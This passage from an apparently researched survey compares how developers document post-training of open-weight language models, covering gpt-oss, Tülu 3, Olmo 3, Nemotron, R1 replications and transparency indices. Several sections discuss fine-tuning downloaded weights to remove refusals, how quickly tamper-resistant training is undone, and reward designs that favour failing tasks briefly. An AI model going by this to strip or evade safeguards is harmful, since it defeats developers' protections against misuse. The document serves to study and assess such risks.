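The tests of factual knowledge also suggest a gap in OpenAI's account of post-training. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the larger model answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly, leaving only 5% unanswered. The smaller one got 91.4% wrong and left 2% unanswered. OpenAI explains that smaller models know less, which accounts for the low number of correct answers but not for how rarely the models declined to guess. Meta and Google both described training models to decline when they don't know the answer, though Google only briefly. OpenAI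 doesn't mention any such training for gpt-oss.

### Testing deliberately altered versions

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become if someone altered it to help with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks. Even the altered versions of the larger model stayed below the "High" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on model abilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed.

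They also did worse than o3, which was below the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not increase it substantially. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The comparison with other open models is the weaker part of this evidence. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found that an altered gpt-oss generally did better than an unaltered version of DeepSeek's R1, then the strongest open model available. Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and OpenAI found in its own comparisons that they were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. The finding that the release would add little thus depends on OpenAI's own tests of models that were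 only weeks old. The standard is also relative, because every new open model raises the level that the next one has to exceed to count as an advance.

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its methods: SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read an early draft of the paper, received details that OpenAI hasn't made public, and had a one-hour question session with the people who did the work. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added a biology test and updated an outdated one.

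OpenAI explains why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations. One was to stop using a biology test in its criteria because the test covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because dropping it would have left a major gap. It doesn't list the eight less urgent recommendations it also didn't act on. Still, readers learn more here about disagreements between a developer and its reviewers than in most documents of this kind.

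The outside review covered the altered versions. The card doesn't mention any outside review of the ordinary safety training, although OpenAI could have shown the same reviewers the data from that training on the same confidential terms.

### Twenty pages on risk, two sentences on data

A rough count shows how the card divides its space.

| Subject | Space in the card |
|---|---|
| Post-training for reasoning and tools, including the chat format | Under 2 pages |
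| Overall approach to safety | 1 page |
| Safety tests of the released models | 5 pages |
| Tests for dangerous abilities, and the outside review | About 14 pages |
| Post-training data | 2 sentences |
| Rewards for the released models | None |
| Post-training settings | The rounding of the weights |

Of the two sentences on data, one is about coding, mathematics and science problems and the other is about conflicting instructions. OpenAI discloses more about the data and rewards for the altered versions, which it didn't release, than for the models it released.

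As of December 2025, the European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry lists no training data for either the base or the finished model, no training code or documentation for it, and no datasheet describing the data. According to the index, the Apache licence covers only the weights, and there is no peer-reviewed paper. The link it gives for the base weights leads to the finished model's files.

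There is a good case for emphasizing risk. OpenAI can fix or withdraw a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and it acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune them to get past refusals. The worst an altered model could do therefore matters more to the release decision than exactly how the model was trained to refuse, since an attacker may remove the refusals anyway. OpenAI had to assess that worst case before release, while it could still withhold the weights.

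Most people don't want to turn gpt-oss into a weapon, and for them the ordinary safety training matters a great deal, but outsiders can't see that training to check it. They can confirm that gpt-oss is worse than o4-mini at protecting system messages, but they would need the training examples to find out why. OpenAI calls for more research on this point. They also can't establish from the weights alone that no reward depended on the chain of thought.

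The irreversibility of releasing weights justifies the 20 pages on risk but not the lack of detail on training. Meta's Llama 3 paper reports tests of dangerous abilities and also gives learning rates and data proportions. Publishing the full safety policies might help attackers look for gaps, but publishing the number of safety examples or the type of reward would hardly help them. Competition is a more likely reason, since a full recipe for gpt-oss would reveal much about o3. At the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that the training data and methods behind OpenAI's most advanced models remained "tightly under wraps".

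### Later releases: safeguard models and a privacy filter

In August 2026, OpenAI's help page on its open-weight models still presented gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, so the company had probably not released a general-purpose successor by then. It has released more specialised models since gpt-oss.

The first were two gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025. OpenAI fine-tuned them from gpt-oss to sort content according to a written policy the developer supplies. A games forum, for instance, could give the model its rules on discussing cheats and have it label each post. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) is nine pages long, nearly all on test results. OpenAI did not repeat the tests of altered versions because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. As before, it put no direct pressure on the chain of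 thought.

The announcement gives a little more detail about the reward. OpenAI describes the models as an open version of an approach it developed for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. It trained that tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. OpenAI doesn't state outright that it trained the open models the same way.

OpenAI published the weights from before and after this extra training, so outsiders can measure what it changed. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger model's accuracy at applying several policies at once rose from 32.5% to 46.3%. But the smaller model's score for obeying a developer's instruction not to say a certain phrase fell from 66.1% to 43.9%. OpenAI doesn't recommend these models for chat, where the drop would matter most. The drop is still a reason to retest gpt-oss's safety behaviour after fine-tuning it for a narrow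 task, because OpenAI didn't intend it.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that finds personal details such as names, addresses and passwords in text so that other software can remove them. In its model card, OpenAI (2026) describes the data more fully than it did for gpt-oss. It trained the model on public and synthetic data, and used a model from the GPT-5 family to label public data that had no labels, with two prompt formats at two levels of reasoning effort. For the synthetic data, OpenAI inserted made-up personal details into natural text and automatically removed faulty examples. The section on training names the training objective but gives no dataset sizes or learning rates. The software includes a command for fine-tuning the model on new data. OpenAI risked less by publishing this because the details of Privacy Filter reveal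 little about how OpenAI trains its reasoning models.

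## Complete recipes and attempts to repeat the partial ones

Outsiders can use OpenAI's fine-tuning command to continue training Privacy Filter, but they cannot repeat the training that produced it. Repeating a model's training requires the data, code and settings from every stage, and a few developers publish all of these.

### Tülu 3: an open recipe on Meta's base models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published its Tülu 3 recipe in November 2024. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes three training stages, SFT, DPO and RLVR, which Ai2 ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The paper notes that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data at the time.

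| Stage | Data that Ai2 released | Weights that Ai2 released |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The full mixture, plus separate sets for instruction following, mathematics and Python | All three sizes after SFT |
| DPO | One mixture of preference pairs for each size | All three sizes after DPO |
| RLVR | Mathematics problems with answers, and instructions that a program can check | All three final models |

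Ai2 also released a reward model, the training code, the evaluation code, and tools for generating preference data and finding test questions in training data. The paper gives settings and discusses methods that didn't reliably help.

Meta post-trained the same base models with its own recipe, so a comparison between the two companies' chat models comes close to isolating post-training. These are the scores for the 405B models:

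| Benchmark | Meta's version | Tülu 3 after SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 66.6 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.4 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 38.5 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 86.8 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 79.0 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

Three quarters of Tülu 3's lead over Meta's model in the average score comes from AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers. The lead is less than half a point on the other nine benchmarks, and Ai2 chose the benchmarks. It is fairer to call the result a draw, but that is still strong for a recipe anyone can copy.

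The intermediate weights show that DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and RLVR then raised it by 7.4, changes that could not be measured from the final weights alone.

The six safety tests are also public, so outsiders can repeat them, unlike Meta's internal tests. DeepSeek-V3, whose own report has no section on safety, scored 72.2 on the same tests in an evaluation run outside DeepSeek.

### Olmo 3: the base model as well

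Tülu 3 starts from Meta's weights, and Meta has not released the pre-training data behind them. For Olmo 3, which comes in 7 and 32 billion parameter sizes, Ai2 trained the base models itself and published the pre-training stage too. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (November 2025), which announced the release, uses the term "model flow" for all of its stages, checkpoints, datasets and dependencies.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists separate SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning datasets for the Think models, which write out their reasoning, and the Instruct models, which answer directly. It also lists the pre-training data, the data preparation and training code, and the training logs. Someone repeating a run can use the logs to check early on whether it is progressing as Ai2's did.

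The data also shows what the base model had seen. Ai2 deliberately mixed instructions and written-out reasoning into a middle training stage of 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for post-training. Readers of Alibaba's card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base have to guess whether that model saw similar data.

The later Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 80.6 on the 2024 AIME, against 80.8 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and leads 78.1 to 70.9 on the 2025 AIME. It trails in programming (83.3 to 90.2 on LiveCodeBench) and on GPQA, a test of hard science questions (57.5 to 67.3). Ai2 trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba. Ai2 therefore caught up with Alibaba in mathematics while publishing everything, though Qwen3-32B was seven months old by then.

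Ettinger and colleagues report cost as elapsed time. The first Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU hour. Post-training took about nine of those days, or 16%, compared with 0.18% of GPU hours for DeepSeek-V3. Much of the difference is because DeepSeek left out its experiments, while Ai2 included the repeated runs of each stage it needed to find good learning rates and other settings. Ai2's figure is a better guide for anyone who has to find their own settings.

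After the November release, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, making more passes through the same prompts. This took about 113,000 GPU hours, slightly more than DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, came out in December and scored over 5 points higher on AIME and over 20 points higher on IFBench, a test of following instructions. An outsider with the same data and code who stopped where Ai2 first stopped would have missed these gains, so the number of training steps is an important detail for a report to disclose.

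### Nemotron 3: Nvidia's partial release

Nvidia releases much, but not all, of its data for the Nemotron 3 models. It trained the smallest, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), with SFT, then reinforcement learning in many environments at once, then RLHF. An environment consists of a set of tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and the check that scores the result. Nvidia published NeMo-Gym, which runs the environments, and NeMo-RL, which does the training.

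For the two larger models, Nvidia published more of the parts that other developers keep back:

| | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 120 billion | 550 billion |
| Base and post-trained weights | Released | Released |
| Reward model for RLHF | Released | Released |
| Post-training data | SFT datasets and reinforcement learning environments | Datasets for SFT and reinforcement learning |

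*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) list what Nvidia released, including the reward models. Releasing these is unusual, and Meta and DeepSeek did not release theirs. Outsiders can use Nvidia's reward models to score new responses exactly as Nvidia did, which helps them interpret the rewards it reports. The name of the Super reward model, Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM, suggests that Nvidia built it from Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model.

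Someone who trains on everything Nvidia released and gets a lower score can't easily tell whether they made an error or needed the examples Nvidia held back.

Nvidia came closer to a complete release with a later, narrower project. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) covers the training of Nemotron 3 Ultra for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs. Nvidia released the SFT examples, the reinforcement learning problems, the weights after each of the two stages, the reinforcement learning recipe and the proofs it submitted to the 2026 olympiad. The paper refers readers to the earlier Ultra report for the SFT procedure. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because they are hard to check, so this release documents a kind of training that the R1 work largely did not. An outsider can repeat the specialised training but has to start from Ultra's weights.

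### Snowball: a public record of every attempt

Marin, an open research project of Stanford University and Open Athena, released Snowball on 29 October 2026. The model has 67 billion parameters and uses two billion for each token. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that all the information needed to reproduce Snowball is public on GitHub and Discord. Feuer promised a full technical report for November.

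Marin made over 100 post-trained versions of Snowball and recorded the data, code, experiments and decisions for each. The released version descends from a chain of 14 models with 15 links between them, which are SFT, RLVR, a preference method called final-token preference optimization, and merging. Most of these checkpoints got worse on at least one benchmark, even though each generation was better overall. Marin's record is more faithful than a conventional report, which would reduce this history to a few consecutive stages. But someone new to the project will find it much harder to read than Ai2's papers, at least until the full report is available.

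Marin says Snowball matches gpt-oss. Across Marin's benchmarks, Snowball had an average rank of 8.13 among comparable models and gpt-oss had 8.93, where lower is better. Marin's test treats a gap in ranks as real only if it is at least 4.14, so the figures support Marin's claim but don't show that Snowball is better. Marin also estimates that Snowball trails the best open-weight models of similar size by nine to fifteen months. The upper estimate is consistent with Snowball matching gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released nearly 15 months earlier.

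### Beam: recipes for fine-tuning

Reflection AI, an American startup, released the weights of its first model, Beam, on 16 October 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the recipes as code templates that users can use to fine-tune Beam. Reflection also released tools to measure how fine-tuning affects the model's abilities and safety guardrails. The templates and tools are useful, but nobody could repeat Beam's training with them.

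Reflection has described its reinforcement learning run mostly by its size. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks on 10,500 GPUs. That is about 19 times as many responses as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. If every GPU ran the whole time, the run took about seven million GPU hours, which is 48 times what DeepSeek reported for all of R1's post-training, and it used much newer chips.

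The run included a penalty for using unnecessary tokens. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model trained with a naive penalty "will just learn to not solve the task". The GRPO formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a model fails a hard task four times, with responses of 9,000, 6,000, 6,000 and 3,000 tokens. Without a penalty, the rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. With a penalty proportional to length, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so training favours the shortest failed attempt. A smaller penalty produces the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor.

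Antonoglou's answer was to use a very large amount of reinforcement learning, after which the model both solves tasks and stays brief. Other developers can infer from this that they would need a lot of training, but not how to set the penalty. Marshall's article gives neither the formula nor the algorithm, and the templates that Deutscher describes serve a different purpose.

### Repeating R1 from the first preprint

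DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 with a preprint that outlined the method clearly but gave few settings and no training data or code. Hugging Face started Open-R1 the same month to rebuild the missing parts. Because R1's weights were public, the project could use R1 to write solutions to public problems, and Mistral later took prompts from the resulting collection for Magistral Small. This approach replaces DeepSeek's supervised fine-tuning data reasonably well, but it does not help with the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

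A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to repeat that part. In *DAPO* (2025), they describe reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that DeepSeek had also used. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 on the 2024 AIME. The team's first run with plain GRPO reached only 30. They then changed the training step by step:

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Adding overlong filtering | 36 |
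| Adding clip-higher | 38 |
| Adding the soft overlong punishment | 41 |
| Adding token-level loss | 42 |
| Adding dynamic sampling | 50 |
| DeepSeek's run | 47 |

With **overlong filtering**, the team excluded responses from the loss if they hit the length limit before finishing. Plain GRPO gave these responses a bad reward, even if their reasoning was sound.

**Clip-higher** raises the upper clipping bound from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. In the first runs, the model's entropy had collapsed and many responses to the same question were nearly identical.

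**The soft overlong punishment** gradually lowers the reward as a response nears the length limit. The punishment is 0 up to 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480. Before it is applied, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets −1, so at 18,432 tokens a correct answer gets 0.5 and a wrong one gets −1.5.

Token-level loss averages over all tokens in a group instead of averaging within each response first. It added only one point, but the team found that it made training more stable.

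**Dynamic sampling** throws out questions that the model always or never solves, and keeps drawing new ones until the batch is full.

Mistral used similar changes for Magistral three months later. The individual gains in the table are less certain than the total, because the team added the changes in only one order. Dynamic sampling might have contributed less than 8 points if it had come first. Gains of one or two points amount to less than one AIME question on average, although the team ran the test 32 times to reduce noise.

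The team released the code, the settings and the 17,000 problems. They had a language model rewrite many of the questions so that each answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new question asked for $a+b+c$. A simple program can then compare answers without recognising equivalent formulas.

The data and base model are the same in every row of the table, so the changes to the algorithm must explain the rise from 30 to 50. This is the best evidence that a developer can name its algorithm correctly and still leave out what makes it work. It does not prove that DeepSeek used the same fixes, because DeepSeek trained on different problems, which may explain some of the original 17-point gap.

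### Longer answers and a base model with a head start

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in GRPO itself. Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the formula's divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Dividing by length penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, and one has 500 tokens and the other 2,000, each token in the longer one gets a quarter of the penalty. The formula therefore favours longer responses when the answer is wrong and shorter ones when it is correct. Liu and colleagues found that without the two divisions, wrong answers stopped getting longer, while accuracy held up. Part of the growth in R1-Zero's response length may therefore have come from the formula, although DeepSeek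 attributed it to the model's own adaptation and many readers took it as a sign of deeper reasoning.

Liu and colleagues used this version of GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model for mathematics, on problems from the public MATH dataset. The model reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME after 27 hours on eight GPUs. That is 216 GPU hours, about 0.2% of the 101,000 that R1-Zero took.

The same paper shows that much of the credit belongs to the base model. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no instructions or chat format. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question, as a chat model would, while DeepSeek-V3's base model was the least likely to answer and mostly continued the text. They suspect that Alibaba included questions joined to their answers in the pre-training data. If so, the Qwen2.5 models had in effect already been through some SFT, and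 a run that starts from one of them is not a true repeat of R1-Zero.

Prompt format can also create an apparent gain from reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 on five mathematics tests with no template, 26.5 with Alibaba's own template and 0.0 with the template from the R1 paper. A researcher who started with R1's template could see the score rise from 0 to 38 and credit reinforcement learning, though the model already scored 38 without a template.

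Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3's base model wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but its responses with such self-checking were not necessarily more accurate than those without it.

Another repeat, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), applied the R1-Zero recipe to various open base models, so its results depend less on the peculiarities of one model family. It averaged the loss over all tokens, as the ByteDance and Tsinghua team did, but unlike that team it kept the penalty for drifting from the reference model. It also kept the division by the standard deviation, which Liu and colleagues had removed. The three projects therefore used different variants of GRPO.

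### Gains from random and wrong rewards

The doubts about Qwen base models grew when researchers trained them on rewards that had nothing to do with the right answer. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues were the first to show, in 2025, that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can improve substantially even with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines three such rewards, following their work:

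- **Random:** each response gets 1 or 0 by the toss of a coin.
- **Inverted:** wrong answers get 1 and correct ones get 0.
- **Majority-incorrect:** the researchers take the model's most common answer to a question where that answer is wrong, and give 1 to responses that match it.

A random reward contains no information about mathematics. Every response in a group is as likely to come out above the mean as below it, so its advantage averages zero over many tosses. An inverted reward does contain information, but it points the wrong way. Replacing each reward $r_i$ with $1-r_i$ turns the mean into one minus the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so

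$$A_i^{\text{inverted}} = \frac{(1-r_i) - (1-\text{mean})}{\text{std}} = -A_i$$

In the earlier example with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, the two correct responses would get −1 and the two wrong ones +1. If a model still gets better at mathematics under such rewards, the improvement has to come from something other than rewarding correct answers.

Researchers disagree about why training with false rewards can improve a model's scores. One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions in pre-training. Almost any further training on mathematics may then be enough to bring out the memorised answers. The title of *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results to "data contamination", and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* tries to locate the parts of the network that switch the model to memorised answers. Ettinger and colleagues also say that test questions in the training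 data can make a false reward as effective as a true one.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasises clipping, arguing that random rewards combined with clipping mostly change the model's entropy without teaching it anything. Clipping could do this because it mostly holds back rare tokens, a problem that clip-higher is meant to reduce. Random updates in both directions might then make the model more likely to write in its usual way. If that way works well for mathematics, the score goes up.

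*Exploration vs Exploitation* rules out contamination of its own training data because none of its datasets appears among the sources that Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. This check is reasonable but not conclusive, because outsiders can't search the pre-training data itself. Both explanations may be true, for different models or tests.

A higher score after training does not show that a published reward design caused it. To claim credit for a reward, a developer should also train the same model on random rewards and report the difference, and preferably repeat the comparison on a base model from another family. The Qwen3 report gives a 15-point gain on AIME from 170 steps of reinforcement learning without this control. DeepSeek also reports no such control for its experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which it ran to show that reinforcement learning works without another reasoning model's output.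 The doubt is weaker for R1-Zero, because the V3 base model it was trained from behaved much less like a chat model in tests by Liu and colleagues. R1-Zero's AIME score also rose by 62 points, far more than most people would attribute to a change in writing habits.

Ai2 built Olmo 3 RL-Zero for this kind of test. It starts reinforcement learning directly from the 7B base model, on mathematics, code, instruction following or a mixture. Because Ai2 had the full pre-training data, it could remove overlaps between that data and the reinforcement learning prompts. Others can check the result or try a false reward on the same model.

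### Which omissions stopped people

The missing settings were the biggest obstacle to repeating the work, although some were easy to guess. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team generated 8,192 responses at a time, 16 for each question, and split them into 16 updates. DeepSeek later disclosed the same numbers for R1-Zero. The clipping bound was much harder to guess. The team began with the usual 0.2, but DeepSeek eventually revealed that it had used 10 for R1's first reinforcement learning stage. Including that value in the preprint might have saved other developers a good deal of computing time.

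The missing code caused problems that publishing the settings alone would not have prevented. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source PPO programs, and all of them divided the loss by response length, though the PPO formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pre-training, where every block of text has the same length and the division is harmless. Two developers could therefore use the same algorithm and the same published settings and still train their models differently.

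The missing mathematics problems mattered little, because competition problems with known answers are easy to find and both teams got good results with sets from public sources. Anyone with enough GPUs could also replace R1's private SFT data by sampling new solutions from the model's weights. Neither substitute works as well for training agents, which need working environments in addition to questions. Feuer writes that very little high-quality reinforcement learning data is public, and that other new labs buy it from brokers. This scarcity makes Nvidia's released environments valuable.

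Infrastructure limited the size of the models used in the attempts to repeat R1. The two teams worked with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. Feuer calls the open-source software for reinforcement learning immature compared with what the leading labs use, and Marin had to build its own system from public components. Better methods and software can matter as much as a larger budget. Ettinger and colleagues report that their changes to both made Olmo 3's reinforcement learning four times as fast.

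Of all the omissions, people took longest to notice the base model's pre-training data, because they could download the weights. DeepSeek had published V3's base weights, but few outsiders could afford to train a model of that size, so most chose Qwen. They could easily run the recipe on Qwen, but without Alibaba's pre-training data they couldn't tell how much of the result came from Qwen's pre-training.

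## The reports side by side

Most of the other developers' documents also omit details whose absence delayed attempts to reproduce R1, though the missing details vary. The comparison below covers nine models. R1 has two rows, one for the January 2025 preprint and one for the expanded paper. Each of the other rows covers everything the developer published about the model's post-training, including model cards and launch posts. The rules for "full" and "absent" follow, and anything in between is "partial".

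| Column | Full | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Every stage from the base model to the finished one, in order, with the algorithm | No stage named |
| Data sources | For most datasets, where the prompts came from and who or what wrote the responses | No source for prompts or responses |
| Data quantities | A size, even a rough one, for the data at every stage | No size, or only percentages without a total |
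| Reward design | What each reward measures and how they combine, in enough detail to write a substitute | Not even the kind of reward |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, number of steps and the algorithm's constants for every stage | None of these |
| Safety steps | The data or rewards that taught the model to behave safely, and test results with figures | No safety training and no safety tests |
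| Released artifacts | The post-training data and the training code | Only finished weights |

Except in the stages column, the marks cover only the training that a document sets out to describe. Magistral doesn't get a full mark for stages because Mistral started from a chat model it never documented, but its other marks aren't lowered for leaving out that model's data and rewards.

| Model | Stages | Data sources | Data quantities | Reward design | Settings | Safety steps | Released artifacts |
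|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Llama 4 | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Gemma 3 | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| R1, preprint | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
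| R1, expanded | Full | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Qwen2.5 | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Qwen3 | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Magistral | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| gpt-oss | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |

Only 12 of the 70 marks are full, and 15 are absent. Llama 4 and gpt-oss account for nine of those 15. No developer has a full mark for settings or for released artifacts.

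Some cells would change under slightly different rules. Qwen3 misses a full mark for stages only because Alibaba doesn't name the algorithm used in the last stage. gpt-oss gets only a partial mark for safety because OpenAI writes many pages on risk but doesn't describe the examples or rewards that taught the model to refuse. Someone who cared more about testing than training could reasonably give it a full mark. "Partial" also covers a wide range of disclosure, since both R1 rows are marked partial for settings even though the preprint gives few of them and the expanded paper gives most.

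Later reports don't always disclose more than earlier ones. Llama 4 has a lower mark than Llama 3 in six of the seven columns, and Qwen3 has a lower mark than Qwen2.5 in three. The Qwen comparison is a little unfair to Qwen3, because the table has no column for scores after each stage, which Alibaba published only for that model. R1's expanded paper, however, has higher marks than its preprint in three columns.

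### Three patterns and their exceptions

**Developers name their algorithms for seven of the nine models**, all except Llama 4 and gpt-oss. But the name alone is a weak disclosure, as the ByteDance and Tsinghua team found with plain GRPO. Google's description of its Gemma 3 methods as "improved" leaves readers with the same problem. Mistral is the clearest exception because it explains each of its changes to GRPO. DeepSeek also eventually published its unusual clipping value.

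**Developers describe rewards for checkable tasks better than rewards for preferences.** This is partly because checkable rewards are easier to describe fully. If a developer states that a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one 0, anyone with the answers can write the program, whereas knowing that a developer trained a reward model on preference pairs isn't enough to score a response. Magistral has the only full mark for reward design because Mistral used no preference reward in that training and so had none to explain.

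The pattern holds for what a reader can reproduce, but it is weaker for how much the developers wrote. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all explain how people or models judged the preference pairs for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and R1. Each of these explanations is more detailed than Alibaba's account of the rule-based rewards in Qwen3's last stage.

**Developers rarely release prompts or judge instructions.** None of the nine models came with its full set of training prompts. Mistral's Magistral Small comes closest, since some of its SFT prompts came from two public collections. DeepSeek is the main exception on judge instructions, because the expanded R1 paper includes some of those it gave V3 for judging answers. The lack of judge instructions is most frustrating for Qwen3, because one of its judges is a public model, and an outsider with suitable questions and reference answers lacks little else.

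### A survey of safeguards

Other researchers have compared such documents too, but with different questions. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, looked for five kinds of safeguard that have a particular bearing on models that anyone can download and alter:

- keeping harmful material out of the training data
- tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make safeguards hard to remove by further training
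- tests of deliberately altered versions
- release in stages, with limited access first
- ways to trace a model and its descendants, such as watermarks in the weights

Casper and colleagues chose ten models using Hugging Face's download figures on 15 October 2025. Among organisations that had released a foundation model that year, they took the ten with the most downloads and then the most downloaded model from each. The list includes Qwen3, R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, plus models from Nvidia, IBM, Microsoft, LG, Z.ai and a group called GSAI-ML, but nothing from Meta or Mistral. For each safeguard, they recorded how much coverage it got in the model's technical report or model card: none, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a whole section or paper.

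Developers mentioned safety-related data curation for six of the ten models. The mention was no more than three sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and a paragraph for gpt-oss. Only OpenAI reported testing altered versions of its model. No developer mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Across the ten models and five practices, 43 of the 50 entries are "no mention".

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer didn't use the safeguard, and that their table is not a scorecard. They suggest that developers may not use these safeguards, that they may use them without reporting it, or that methods that work well may not exist yet. The last explanation is quite plausible for tamper-resistant training because, according to their review, independent testers could undo the best methods with several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

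The survey also deliberately leaves out some safety work. Casper and colleagues didn't count separate safety classifiers, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, because people who run the weights can leave them out. They also excluded ordinary safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse, because it isn't specific to open-weight models. As a result, R1 has "no mention" in all five categories, although DeepSeek describes a safety reward model in the expanded paper. Qwen3 gets credit for data curation, although its post-training section has nothing on safety. The survey and the comparison table don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only one of them would get the wrong idea of which developer wrote more about safety.

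For R1, the survey cites the Nature article of September 2025 rather than the preprint, which had no safety tests. It doesn't specify whether the review included the article's supplement, which contains much of the detail. This probably made no difference to the result, because nothing that DeepSeek added on safety falls into the five categories. The same question about versions comes up for IBM's Granite 3.3, for which the survey cites a report on Granite 3.0.

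The choice of documents may have mattered more. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a disclosure page on DeepSeek's website, where the company says it filters hate speech, pornography and violence out of raw training data. This is safety-related data curation, but the survey didn't count it because it covered only technical reports and model cards.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

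*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which appears to be the latest edition, rates companies instead of documents. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from training data to protection for whistleblowers. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the index's team gathered the information with help from an AI agent.

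About a dozen indicators bear on post-training. They cover the stages of training and the aim of each, the sources of human-written and synthetic data, the instructions and pay of data workers, the abilities post-training was meant to improve, the safety measures added in post-training, and the training code. No indicator specifically covers rewards, learning rates or the number of preference pairs. A developer could get every point on post-training and still leave out the settings outsiders needed most when they tried to reproduce R1.

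The index rates each company on one flagship model. For Google, Mistral and OpenAI that model was closed, so the index has no scores for Gemma, Magistral or gpt-oss. The table gives the share of points earned in each of four groups of indicators.

| Developer | Model | Data acquisition | Data properties | Capabilities | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 17% | 20% | 50% | 0% |
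| DeepSeek | R1 | 17% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 8% | 0% | 25% | 80% |

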